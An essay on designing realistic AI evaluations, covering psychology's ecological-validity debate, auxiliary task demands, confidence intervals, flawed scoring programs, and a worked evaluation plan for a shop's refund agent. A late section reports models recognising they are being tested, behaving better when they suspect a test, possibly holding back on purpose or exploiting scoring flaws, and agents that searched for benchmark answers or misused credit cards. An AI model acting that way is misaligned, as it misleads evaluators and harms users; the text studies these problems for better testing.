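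Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, answered with a parable about chemists who want to give up test tubes and study rising dough and rusting armour instead. They argue that everyday settings contain so many uncontrolled causes that a result from one may not even hold in another. They criticise a study of whether stereotypes about drivers affect people's memories of real traffic accidents. The researcher measured the stereotypes after the accidents, which might have changed them, and could not know what each witness had seen. Only 13 of 500 cases allowed a comparison of drivers with witnesses.

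Banaji and Crowder's favourite counterexample began with an artificial finding, that people can repeat fewer words in order when the words take longer to say. Two other psychologists noticed that the names of digits take longer to say in Welsh than in English. They correctly predicted that Welsh schoolchildren would do worse than English ones on the digit-repetition part of an IQ test, but not on the other parts. Banaji and Crowder conclude that the more complex a phenomenon is, the more it needs controlled study.

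In their reply, *On the demise of everyday memory* (1991), Ceci and Bronfenbrenner object that people, unlike chemicals, choose and change their situations, so an experiment that fixes the situation removes part of the behaviour. Kvavilashvili and Ellis add that Banaji and Crowder attacked a position nobody held by 1989. Neisser had written in 1976 that he did not want an end to laboratory experiments, and by 1988 he was praising recent ones. The memory researcher Endel Tulving called the dispute "little more than a tempest in the teapot". Banaji (2011) later described the movement's mistake as confusing research that people can use with research that looks realistic.

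Douglas Mook had already defended artificial experiments on different grounds in 1983, arguing that many of them are not meant to estimate anything about the world. An experiment may instead test a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen at all. His best example is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which could choose between a wire "mother" with a rubber nipple and a warm one covered in terry cloth. Wild monkeys never face that choice, but it tested the theory that infants love their mothers only because mothers feed them. If that theory were right, the monkeys should have preferred the wire mother, but they preferred the cloth one.

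### Which AI tests have to be realistic

Mook's defence covers many artificial AI tests. HANS, the set of sentence pairs about doctors and actors, doesn't represent what people write, but it doesn't have to, because it tests the theory that models answer inference questions by matching words. That theory predicts failure on exactly those pairs. The defence also covers demonstrations. If one language model with no robot training walks a four-legged robot through a maze, that shows it can be done, however odd the maze.

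It does not cover a company that cites a score on medical exam questions as evidence that a chatbot can advise patients. The company is estimating real-world performance, so Neisser's third charge fully applies. Developers often use the same benchmark for both purposes, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular conclusion needs a realistic test than whether the benchmark is realistic enough.

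Banaji and Crowder's argument is strongest when researchers want to test a general principle, such as that longer tasks make models lose track of what they have done. Researchers can vary the length of a laboratory task and keep the rest the same, while real jobs that take longer also tend to be harder in other ways. Ceci and Bronfenbrenner's reply matters most for agents, because they partly create the situations they have to deal with.

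### Knowing and doing

A failure on a realistic task is hard to interpret because it can have many causes. A robot may fail because it didn't see the object, chose a bad plan or moved its hand badly, or because the test harness sent it an old picture. A wrong answer to an exam question can also mislead, but it has fewer possible causes.

Psychologists and linguists distinguish *competence*, what someone knows, from *performance*, what they do when they have to show it. Noam Chomsky made the distinction central to linguistics in 1965, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses how it applies to language models. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating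 in mid-air than at one resting on something. They seem to know that things fall, and drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a failure reflects a missing ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that the missing ability is language itself.

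Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Two of them are to give the machine human limits, for example by blurring its input as the eye does, and to give people the machine's limits. Image classifiers have to pick from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why they confidently label some patterns of meaningless noise "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

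The last is to give people and machines each the version of the task that suits them. People recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the patch shrinks slightly further. Researchers chose patches by testing people, then showed the same patches to image classifiers, whose accuracy fell only gradually. They took this as a deep difference in how the two see. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, chose patches by testing the machine instead, and its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

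### Auxiliary demands, measured

Auxiliary demands are the obstacles in a test that separate performance from competence. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured the effect of these demands by testing the same ability in two ways on 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

In one of Hu and Frank's questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. In the demanding version, the model had to write the answer, while in the other, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities it gave to the right answer and the tempting one. They did the same with number puzzles. For grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage, they posed the task as a question in the demanding version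 and measured the probabilities the model gave to the sentences or words in the other.

Models generally scored lower on the demanding version. The gap was larger for smaller models, and this interaction with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, all except the chair-and-coat type of problem. When Hu and Frank tested one model on number puzzles and word prediction at ten points in its training, the gap shrank as training went on. A researcher using only the demanding version might conclude that an ability appears suddenly at a certain size, when the larger models have only become able to cope with the test.

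Reducing a test's auxiliary demands is different from making the tested skill easier to perform. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while putting the sum in a story adds a demand for reading. MMLU does rather well at keeping auxiliary demands low, because choosing among options is less demanding than writing an answer. But the options also provide clues, as Hu and Frank acknowledge, so reducing auxiliary demands can also let a model answer correctly without the knowledge being tested.

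Hu and Frank tested small, old models and did not study robots, but their reasoning also applies to robots. It suggests that an awkward control scheme will lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. Part of the rapid improvement on embodied tests may therefore come from models getting better at using the control schemes rather than from better perception or planning.

### One plate on the floor

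Suppose a language model controls a robot arm that has to put a plate into a dishwasher rack, and the plate ends up on the floor. An evaluator can look for the cause by repeating the episode with one source of difficulty removed.

| What the evaluator changes | Likely obstacle if the robot now succeeds |
|---|---|
| Supplies the exact positions of the plate and the rack | Vision |
| Supplies the order of the steps, such as pulling the rack out first | Planning |
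| Replaces finger movements with a single command to grasp the plate | Control |
| Pauses the world while the model is working out its next move | Delay in the harness or the model |

Ablations work only with enough episodes, because the causes of failure combine. If vision succeeds in 50% of episodes, planning in 90% and control in 10%, and the plate reaches the rack only when all three succeed, the success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 4.5%. Supplying the exact positions in place of vision raises it only to 9%, so an evaluator who runs ten episodes has a 39% chance (0.91¹⁰) of seeing no successes. The evaluator may then decide that vision was fine, although it was failing half the time. Fixing control alone raises the rate to 45%, an improvement the evaluator will almost certainly see in ten episodes. Ablations therefore find the worst obstacle first and can miss others until that one is removed.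 In the RoboColiseum ablations, where GPT-6 Astra already succeeded at most tasks, the researchers learned more from the number of decisions it needed than from its success rate.

A matched human condition tests whether the harness itself makes the task too hard. A person sits at a screen, sees only the pictures the model saw, and has only the model's commands and time limit. If people can't get the plate into the rack either, the model's failure is weak evidence of what it lacks. If they manage easily, the fault is more likely to lie with the model. Animal-AI lacked this condition, since the children could act continuously and the models couldn't. Firestone had warned in 2020 that results from its competition would be hard to interpret for this kind of reason. The human scores also have to come from actual trials, because people working through a robot's camera will drop some plates too.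 Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against comparing machines with an inflated idea of human competence.

Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on the claim being tested. If researchers want to know whether the model understands that plates break, controlling fingers is an auxiliary demand, and they should remove it. If a family wants to know whether the robot can load the dishwasher, controlling fingers is part of the job. A realistic test can measure how often the robot drops plates, which is enough for the family, but the engineers who have to improve the robot need the ablations to find out why it drops them.

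### How precise the answers are

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid. If those were independent trials, the usual 95% interval for a success rate *p* from *n* trials would be

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which gives 0.61 ± 0.096, or roughly 51% to 71%. A model that scores 88% on MMLU's 14,079 test questions gets an interval of half a point either way. To measure the robot's success rate that precisely, Artificial Analysis would have needed about 32,000 episodes.

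The half-point margin of error applies only to performance on the benchmark itself. The invented company's model A answers 95% of quiz questions correctly but resolves 45% of requests at the support desk. A quiz with 14,000 questions would measure its quiz accuracy to within about 0.4 points, but as an estimate of its performance at the desk, the score would still be 50 points too high. Adding questions would make the quiz score more precise without reducing that error. Testing the model on 100 real requests would estimate its performance at the desk to within about 10 points.

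The quiz is better for choosing between models A and B, which differ by five points on both tests. It is long enough to detect the difference easily, while at the desk the company would need about 1,500 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The interval of 51% to 71% is also too simple, because the 100 episodes came from ten tasks with ten episodes each. Astra succeeded in every episode of four tasks, in none of the washing machine episodes, and in 21 of the 50 episodes from the other five tasks. The implications depend on which robot work the number is supposed to describe.

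- For *the same ten tasks in new scenes*, the interval is too wide. Most of the variation was between tasks, and the tasks would stay the same. Counting only the variation within tasks gives at most about 7 points either way, or 54% to 68%.
- For *other household tasks*, it is far too narrow. There are then ten results rather than 100, and they range from 0% to 100%. Even if the five middling tasks were equally difficult, the interval would be about 26 points either way, or 35% to 87%.

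The wider interval assumes that the ten tasks are a random sample of household work, which they are not. Running more episodes of the same tasks would hardly narrow it. An evaluator who has time for 100 episodes and wants to generalise to new tasks would learn more from running 50 tasks twice each.

MMLU's confidence interval also leaves out the effect of prompt style. It accounts for chance in which questions were selected, but changing the prompt style moved scores by 4 to 5 points, about ten times as much as the interval allows for.

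### When the scoring is wrong

Hundreds of the answers in MMLU's key were wrong, but a specialist can usually find such a mistake by reading the question. Realistic tests often use a program to decide whether an agent succeeded, and that program has to correctly judge anything the agent might do.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports an audit that found faults in several well-known agent tests. One of them, τ-bench, simulates customers who contact an airline's support desk, and scores an agent largely by whether the airline's database ends up in the right state. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, in which case the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Other faults make a test too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 problems that one of its models had not reliably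 solved in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the software repair test. At least 59% had serious faults, often tests that rejected working repairs. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI selected problems that were hard for its model. The 2025 audit also found that SWE-bench Verified's tests could be too weak to catch faulty repairs.

A success rate of 60% might count some agents that did nothing as successes and some that did the job as failures. Someone reading a leaderboard can't see either kind of error.

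### A market that produced its own result

When people and institutions are simulated, researchers may also attribute to the agents a result that the simulation itself produced. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) found this problem in a hotel market they had simulated, where the same language model played both the seller and the buyer of a room. They wanted to know whether two rules for the seller would make trades better for buyer and seller combined. One rule stopped the seller from asking about the buyer's budget, and the other stopped it from forcing extras, such as breakfast or a view, into the basic price.

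The two rules together raised the combined benefit for all three sizes of model that Zhu and Chang tried, but the comparison changed the form of the offer along with the rules. Under the rules, the seller listed extras separately, and a program picked the best ones for the buyer. Without the rules, the seller had to offer a single package, which the buyer could only accept or reject. Zhu and Chang ran the comparison again, using the same form of offer and the same method of choosing with and without the rules.

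| Size of model (billions of parameters) | Gain in the first version | Gain with the same offer form |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Only the loss for the middle model is clearly different from zero, and it goes the wrong way.

Each of these figures also rests on a single conversation per buyer. Zhu and Chang took the four buyers with the largest gains under the biggest model and repeated their conversations three times. Their average gain fell from +229 to +37.6, with an interval from −34.2 to +109.3. The original gains were exaggerated because they were selected as the largest of many noisy results. Zhu and Chang computed the interval from the four buyers' averages rather than the twelve separate runs, since running the same buyer again doesn't add a new case.

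Zhu and Chang then checked whether the "self-interested" seller was self-interested. When they prompted it more strongly to make a profit, its profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8. That check covered only three buyers, so it doesn't prove that the seller ignored its instructions, but it gives no evidence that the seller was pursuing profit. By contrast, a simple program that did maximise profit already produced the best possible combined result without the two rules. Adding them helped buyers by 44.0 and hurt the seller by 68.5, a net loss of 24.5. The rules produced a net gain only when the seller was programmed to make buyers take extras that cost more than they were worth.

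Zhu and Chang conclude that their simulation can't show whether the rules work, not that the rules are useless. Their repair, using the same offer form in both conditions, made the hotel experiment better controlled and also removed an artefact that no real hotel guest would have met. This counts against the idea that control and realism always compete. *A New Way to Think About Internal and External Validity* argues that the trade-off between the two kinds of validity is false in the senses that matter most, and that they can rise or fall together.

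### Simulators, robots and upkeep

Physical simulators introduce their own artefacts because they approximate friction, soft materials and the moment when a finger touches a plate. A grip that holds in simulation may slip on a real table, and the reverse can happen if the simulator makes objects too slippery. Even a simulator that ranks robots correctly may therefore misjudge how many plates each will drop in a real kitchen.

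Simulator drift can also change a model's scores when the model itself hasn't changed. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists this drift among the burdens of maintaining an embodied benchmark. Maintainers also have to debug the scoring, replace hidden tests that may have leaked, manage licences for 3D models and, for real robots, manage safety. MMLU is a file of questions, so keeping it available takes almost no work.

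Language models can now write tasks and build scenes, but Lai and colleagues conclude that this automation mostly shifts the expense of such benchmarks from creating tasks to checking them. A model may produce a thousand kitchen tasks in an afternoon, but someone still has to check that each one is solvable, that the instruction has one meaning and that the program detects success correctly. Many defects appear only after agents have tried the tasks. Lai and colleagues give no totals, because few teams publish comparable figures for money or working hours.

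### Replacing the simulator with pictures

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Static and Plugged*, propose a way to avoid most of these costs. They argue that success in a physical task depends on a few key moments, such as identifying the right object or gripping it in the right place, and that the movement in between matters little. Their StaticEmbodiedBench therefore uses pictures of those moments instead of a simulator. By their estimate, testing an item takes 0.1 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds in simulation or on a real robot, and the robot costs at least $10,000. The time saved may be greater for language models that control robots, since GPT-6 Astra needed about half an hour per task in the RoboColiseum ablations.

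The first of the benchmark's two parts tests planning models with 1,000 questions about pictures. The tasks include breaking an instruction into steps, noticing details, and working out what to do next from a picture taken partway through a task. The best of 19 models scored 62.5% overall, with 88.7% on breaking an instruction into steps but only 53.1% on questions that start partway through a task. GPT-6 Astra later had similar trouble keeping track of unfinished work, so a static test can detect at least some of what interactive tests find.

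The second part tests policies that control a robot's movements. A person guided a real robot arm through 100 tasks on a table, such as pushing a cup. The policy is given a picture of the starting scene and predicts a series of movements, which are scored by their distance from the person's. The score falls logarithmically from 100 points at 1 millimetre to 0 at 1 metre, so a distance of *d* millimetres gets 100 × (1 − log₁₀(*d*)/3). A hand that is 1 centimetre off gets 67 points, though it might miss the handle of the cup. A policy that successfully reaches the cup from the other side gets a low score, even if its route is equally good.

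Xiao and colleagues did check the second part on a real arm. They ran one policy, Octo, on 50 of the tasks, and people scored the results. Octo's static scores correlated 0.63 with its real scores for position, 0.62 for rotation and 0.73 for the gripper, an average of 0.66. With 50 tasks, the true correlation behind a measured 0.66 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.79.

Because only one policy was tested, the correlation shows that tasks on which Octo scored well in the static test also tended to go well on the arm. It doesn't show that a policy with a higher static score beats one with a lower score, which is what readers of a leaderboard want to know. Testing that would take real runs with many policies. Xiao and colleagues didn't check the picture questions at all. They say that for planning and decisions the gap between static and interactive results "can often be negligible",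 but correct answers didn't guarantee success in the medical study, where the models could answer correctly and their users still went wrong.

The pictures also come from episodes that someone else carried out, so a model never sees the consequences of its own mistakes or has to recover from them. De Vries and colleagues made the same complaint about dialogue tests in which every conversation has gone well up to the point being tested. StaticEmbodiedBench is an easy way to find models that can't recognise the plate or don't know what to do with it, but it can't show how often the other models will get the plate into the rack.

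### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Psychologists have long worried that people don't. Banaji and Crowder describe an experiment in which Eric Wanner tested whether people remember the exact wording of a sentence or only its meaning. He read participants what seemed to be the instructions for an experiment, then tested their memory of a sentence from those instructions. They hadn't tried to memorise anything, because they didn't know the test had begun.

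A language model may detect that it is being tested from clues such as a customer who writes in perfect paragraphs, or a company whose files were all created on the same day. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a random test a higher probability than a random piece of real use 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

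Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit in 2025. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on what it took the situation to be. Models that are better at noticing details in general will probably also be better at noticing clues that they are being tested.

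The effect is likely to be greatest in tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it will deceive a customer to close a sale. Tests of ability are probably less affected, because knowing that a washing machine is part of a test doesn't help a robot get laundry into it. But this holds only if the model is trying to do the task. A model that suspects a test could hold back on purpose or look for a weakness in the scoring program.

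More realism should help if it removes clues that the model is being tested, but a more elaborate test is not always more convincing. Needham and colleagues found that both models and people were better at recognising tests in which a model acts as an agent than tests that consist of chat. An evaluator has to invent more details for an agent's environment, and any of them may look wrong. Evaluators can avoid most invented details by replaying real conversations up to a certain point and letting a new model write the next reply. However, the test ends after that reply, so it cannot show how the model deals with the consequences.

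## How to design an evaluation by this principle

An evaluator can't remove every source of error from a realistic test, but can decide beforehand which errors would undermine the conclusion. Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to answer customers' messages, look up orders and issue refunds. (All figures about the shop are invented.) Its evaluation could follow nine steps:

1. State the claim that the score must support.
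2. Describe the population of situations the claim covers.
3. Sample from that population.
4. Choose which features of the setting to keep and which to simplify.
5. Set the scoring rule.
6. Collect human baselines under matched conditions.
7. Add ablations and narrow diagnostic tests.
8. Check the score against outcomes in use.
9. Report uncertainty and limits.

### The claim

The shop has to decide whether the agent may act alone or only draft replies for staff to approve. Palia and colleagues advise starting from such a decision and writing down the exact claim it requires. For example, the shop might claim that this version of the agent, with these tools and permissions, will correctly resolve at least 80% of chat requests over the next three months, including at least 95% of the hazardous ones. A claim like "the agent is good at customer service" is too vague for any result to contradict.

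The maker of a household robot could claim that the robot will load the dishwasher without breaking anything on 99 evenings out of 100 in its first customers' homes. This claim is much narrower than saying the robot understands kitchens, and much easier to check.

### The requests and how to sample them

The shop can start with last year's chat records. Each test case should cover a customer's whole problem, from the first message to the refund or the last complaint, because an agent can answer every message politely and never solve the problem. A shop without records could collect some by having a hidden human operator play the agent, as in de Vries and colleagues' simulation.

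Staff often summarise a case after they know how it ended, which can make the case easier to solve. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) measured this effect in emergency medicine. Benchmark-style case descriptions made diagnosis 11 to 20 percentage points easier for models than a reconstruction of what was on record when the patient arrived. Deleting the names of diagnoses from the descriptions did not reduce the gap. The shop should therefore give the agent the customer's own messages and the order records as they stood on the day the customer wrote.

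Suppose staff sort the year's requests into three kinds, and the agent then attempts a sample of each.

| Kind | Example | Share of requests | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A customer asks where a parcel is | 70% | 95% |
| Ambiguous | A customer with two recent orders writes, "It doesn't work, can I swap it?" | 25% | 70% |
| Hazardous | Someone asks for a $900 refund to a new card | 5% | 40% |

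Weighting each kind by how often it occurs gives

0.70 × 95 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.05 × 40 = 86%.

Weighting the three kinds equally gives

(95 + 70 + 40) / 3 ≈ 68%.

The first figure estimates the share of next month's requests that the agent will resolve if the mix of requests stays the same. The second shows how evenly the agent copes with different kinds of request. An agent can't score well on it by mastering only the most common kind, but the figure doesn't describe a real month, since nobody expects a third of the requests to be hazardous. Equal weights also make sense when nobody knows how often each kind of task occurs. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, uses an equally weighted average and presents it as a summary of its finite list of tasks.

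Requests that are rare but harmful to get wrong need extra sampling. If the shop drew 300 requests at random, only about 15 would be hazardous, and the 40% success rate on them would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Drawing 100 of each kind reduces that to about 10 points. The shop can still calculate the overall 86% by weighting the success rate for each kind by its true share of requests, and the margin of error on that figure is about 4 points under both plans. The shop must draw the extra hazardous requests at random from all the hazardous ones, or the 40% will describe only the cases that somebody chose.

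The evaluation also needs to report results separately for routine, ambiguous and hazardous requests. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive each month, and a failure costs $2 on a routine request, $10 on an ambiguous one and $200 on a hazardous one.

| Kind | Failures per month | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 350 | $700 |
| Ambiguous | 750 | $7,500 |
| Hazardous | 300 | $60,000 |

Hazardous requests make up 5% of requests and 88% of the cost. If an update raised success on routine requests to 98% but lowered it on hazardous ones to 10%, the frequency-weighted score would rise from 86% to 86.6%. A manager who saw only that score would approve the update, even though it would raise the monthly cost from $68,200 to $97,780.

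The shop will also want to search for failures, for example by having staff pose as thieves. One confirmed refund to a thief is reason enough to fix the agent, even if nobody knows how often it would happen. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports that when testers could run only 20% of a benchmark's tasks, a method that used a language model to choose them found more failures than random choice on all ten agent benchmarks studied. But the failure rate in a set chosen this way doesn't show how often customers will encounter failures. Palia and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state in every report whether a figure is for discovering failures or for estimating their frequency.

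### What to keep and what to simplify

A feature of the setting has to stay if removing it could change which requests the agent resolves.

| Feature | Keep | Simplify |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Typing errors, photographs, messages that arrive one at a time | Replace real names and addresses with invented ones |
| Tools | The same records, permissions and error messages | Run them on a copy of the shop's database |
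| Users | Impatience, missing information, dishonesty | Let actors or language models play the customers |
| Time limits | Customers who leave if the agent takes too long | Skip the days spent waiting for a parcel |
| Consequences | Refunds that appear in the ledger, customers who react to mistakes | Move no real money |

Users are the hardest part of a task to imitate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that language models playing users are too cooperative, which inflates the agents' scores. A shop testing its agent with simulated customers could have a few dozen people play some of the same customers and see how far the agent's success rate falls.

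For the robot, the simulated kitchen has to include the physics that the claim depends on. As *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out, a benchmark can't test whether an agent knows that sponges absorb liquid if the simulator doesn't model absorption. In a test of loading a dishwasher, plates have to be able to slip and break, but the colour of the curtains doesn't matter.

### The scoring rule

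The UIUC Kang Lab's page on agent benchmarks describes two separate requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the scoring correctly shows whether the agent solved it.

For outcome validity, the shop needs to know what happened to the money. Palia and colleagues distinguish between what an agent says it did, the request it sent to a tool, the tool's reply, the resulting change in the records, and whether the agent had the authority to make that change. The shop could score a refund as a pass only if the right amount went to the right account, the policy allowed it, the agent told the customer the truth, and nothing else in the records changed.

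An evaluation has to check more than the form of the agent's messages. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), a program checked documents for named files, required sections and certain quoted values. One document got full marks although 22 of its 28 distinct DOIs, the codes that identify published articles, were invented. A program that only looked for a policy clause in the agent's reply would likewise accept an invented clause.

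The shop should also test the scoring on agents whose results it can predict. One that does nothing should fail every request that calls for action, and one that refunds everybody should fail most of the hazardous requests. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide published by the AI company Hugging Face, describes a real case. The task was to fit curves to the peaks in spectra of graphene and report a ratio that indicates defects. According to a Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a script that read off the heights of the peaks without fitting anything got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. The revised scoring therefore also checks the fitted values of each peak.

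A pass-or-fail score suits a refund, but it discards information when a task yields a quantity, such as the speed of a program. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks. On one of them, ALE-Bench, the ten best agents had different contest scores but tied when scored only on whether they beat the median human. Hu recommends giving graded credit and reporting cost separately. The shop could likewise record the time and money spent on each request separately, so that a quick reply doesn't make up for a wrong refund.

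### Comparing the agent with staff

The fairest comparison is with the shop's trained staff, working on the same sampled requests with the same records, tools and time limits. Suppose the staff resolve 97% of routine requests, 75% of ambiguous ones and 92% of hazardous ones. The agent would then trail them by 2, 5 and 52 points, respectively. This would suggest that the ambiguous requests are difficult for both the staff and the agent, while the hazardous ones are difficult mainly for the agent.

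Ying and colleagues recommend keeping ambiguous items in a test, and they distinguish two reasons people disagree about them. Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle the answer. If a customer doesn't say which of two orders is faulty, for example, the agent should ask. At other times people interpret the task differently, as staff might if the policy allows returns "within a reasonable time". Several staff should handle each ambiguous request independently. If they split evenly between a refund and a replacement, the shop can accept either or rewrite the policy.

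### Finding out why the agent fails

The agent failed 60 of the 100 hazardous requests in the sample. The shop could rerun those 60 with the customer's identity already checked. If 45 now succeed, the agent can probably apply the refund policy but doesn't check who is asking. The shop should also rerun the same 60 unchanged, since some will succeed the second time by luck.

The records of each attempt can reveal causes of failure that the score doesn't show. In Hugging Face's graphene example, one model failed 13 times, 11 of them because it produced no results file and only two because it fit the curves wrongly. The records of successful attempts are worth reading too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that agents searched online for the benchmark instead of solving the task, and misused credit cards when booking flights.

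An agent may also score well for reasons unrelated to ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions. The horse couldn't answer if the questioner didn't know the answer or if the questioner's face was hidden. A language model that plays a customer could similarly give away answers if its instructions include the correct resolution. The shop can remove the resolution and see whether the agent still succeeds.

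Changing a familiar rule shows whether the agent reads the policy. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" with the alphabet reordered. People solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, but the models did substantially worse. The shop could change its return period from 30 days to 17 in the test copy. An agent that still tells customers they have 30 days is probably relying on what it has learned about shops in general.

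Similar controls exist for the robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a benchmark, Embodied First Exam, that pairs settings with different access to information. In one setting, the agent can read the simulator's full state and restart without limit. An agent that succeeds only in that setting may have trouble with perception or with recovering from mistakes. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) examined household tasks in the simulated environment ALFWorld and suggests publishing two more scores with every success rate. One comes from a fixed script that doesn't react to what happens, and the other from a version of the tasks with an altered interface. If a script that always looks for mugs in the same cupboards does nearly as well as the agent, the test hardly requires perception.

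### Checking the score against real requests

The shop can now let the agent draft replies to live requests, with staff approving each action. Later, it can let the agent handle a small random share of the safer requests alone. Staff should check a random sample of the results, including cases with customers who stopped writing, who may have given up. They should also count disputed payments and customers who come back within two weeks with the same problem.

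Suppose the agent resolves 78% of live requests instead of the predicted 86%. Staff find that the mix has changed to 55% routine, 35% ambiguous and 10% hazardous, perhaps because customers now track parcels on the website. With the success rates from the test, that mix would give

0.55 × 95 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.10 × 40 ≈ 81%.

The change in the mix of requests therefore accounts for about five points of the eight-point gap. The other three may be due to chance, since the original estimate had a margin of 4 points, or the test requests may have been easier than live ones of the same kind. Comparing test and live success rates within each kind would help the shop decide between these explanations.

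This trial checks the forecast for one agent. To find out whether the test also ranks agents correctly, the shop would have to try several on live requests. The robot's maker needs real trials for the same reason. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) concludes that a simulated score represents real performance only once it agrees with the results of real trials.

### What to report

The shop should report the three success rates with their margins of error, as well as the average. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

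It also has to identify the harness. In an audit of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents in a computer's command line, replacing the harness lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points, according to the Korean summary of Hugging Face's guide. The gap shrank when the agent had more time for each task, so the auditors attribute it to the time limit rather than ability. Readers often can't check such details. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored how fully papers describe their evaluations, from 0 to 1. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone, so the exact figures are uncertain.

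Palia and colleagues propose ending every report with a short statement of what the evidence supports, what it doesn't establish and what should happen next. The shop's could read as follows:

> The test supports the claim that the March version of the agent, with permission to refund up to $1,000, will resolve at least 80% of chat requests while the mix of requests stays the same. It contradicts the claim that the agent will resolve 95% of hazardous requests, and it does not establish how the agent will handle telephone calls or a product recall. Staff should handle hazardous requests, and the shop should repeat the test after any change of model, tools or policy.

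Palia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown records like this to improve decisions, and that filling them in could become a mere formality.

### Where the published advice agrees and conflicts

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define what they want to measure, measure only that, build a representative set of items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. For the shop, preparing for contamination mainly means setting the test requests aside before anyone uses the chat records to improve the agent.

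Mitchell's *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026) draws on research with babies and animals. It advises researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, test alternative explanations, vary the test items, investigate how a system gets its answers, separate performance from competence, and study failures, including results that contradict their hypotheses. Steunebrink's *How to Create a Benchmark* (2026) focuses on agents. It argues that tasks should have genuine business or industrial value, be written or specified by domain experts, and fall within the "frontier difficulty band", and that results should include diagnostic information as well as an average.

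All three want designers to learn from failures, but they differ more on difficulty. The best current systems presumably complete a task in the frontier band sometimes and fail it sometimes, which makes it useful for comparing them. But a representative sample of the shop's requests is 70% routine, and the agent resolves nearly all of those. If the shop dropped them as too easy, it could no longer estimate the 86%. Mitchell argues that AI needs more rigorous evaluation methods rather than harder benchmarks. The shop can use difficult requests to choose between agents and a representative sample to forecast how well the chosen agent will do.

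Ying and colleagues prefer tasks that combine several abilities, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends including tasks that isolate each ability, so that researchers can diagnose weaknesses precisely. Bean and colleagues also warn against unrelated demands that affect the score. The shop needs both kinds of task, because only a whole request can show whether the agent resolves it, and when the agent fails, a narrower test can show why. Ablation, which Ying and colleagues also advise, helps connect the two by removing or supplying one piece of information within an otherwise complete task.

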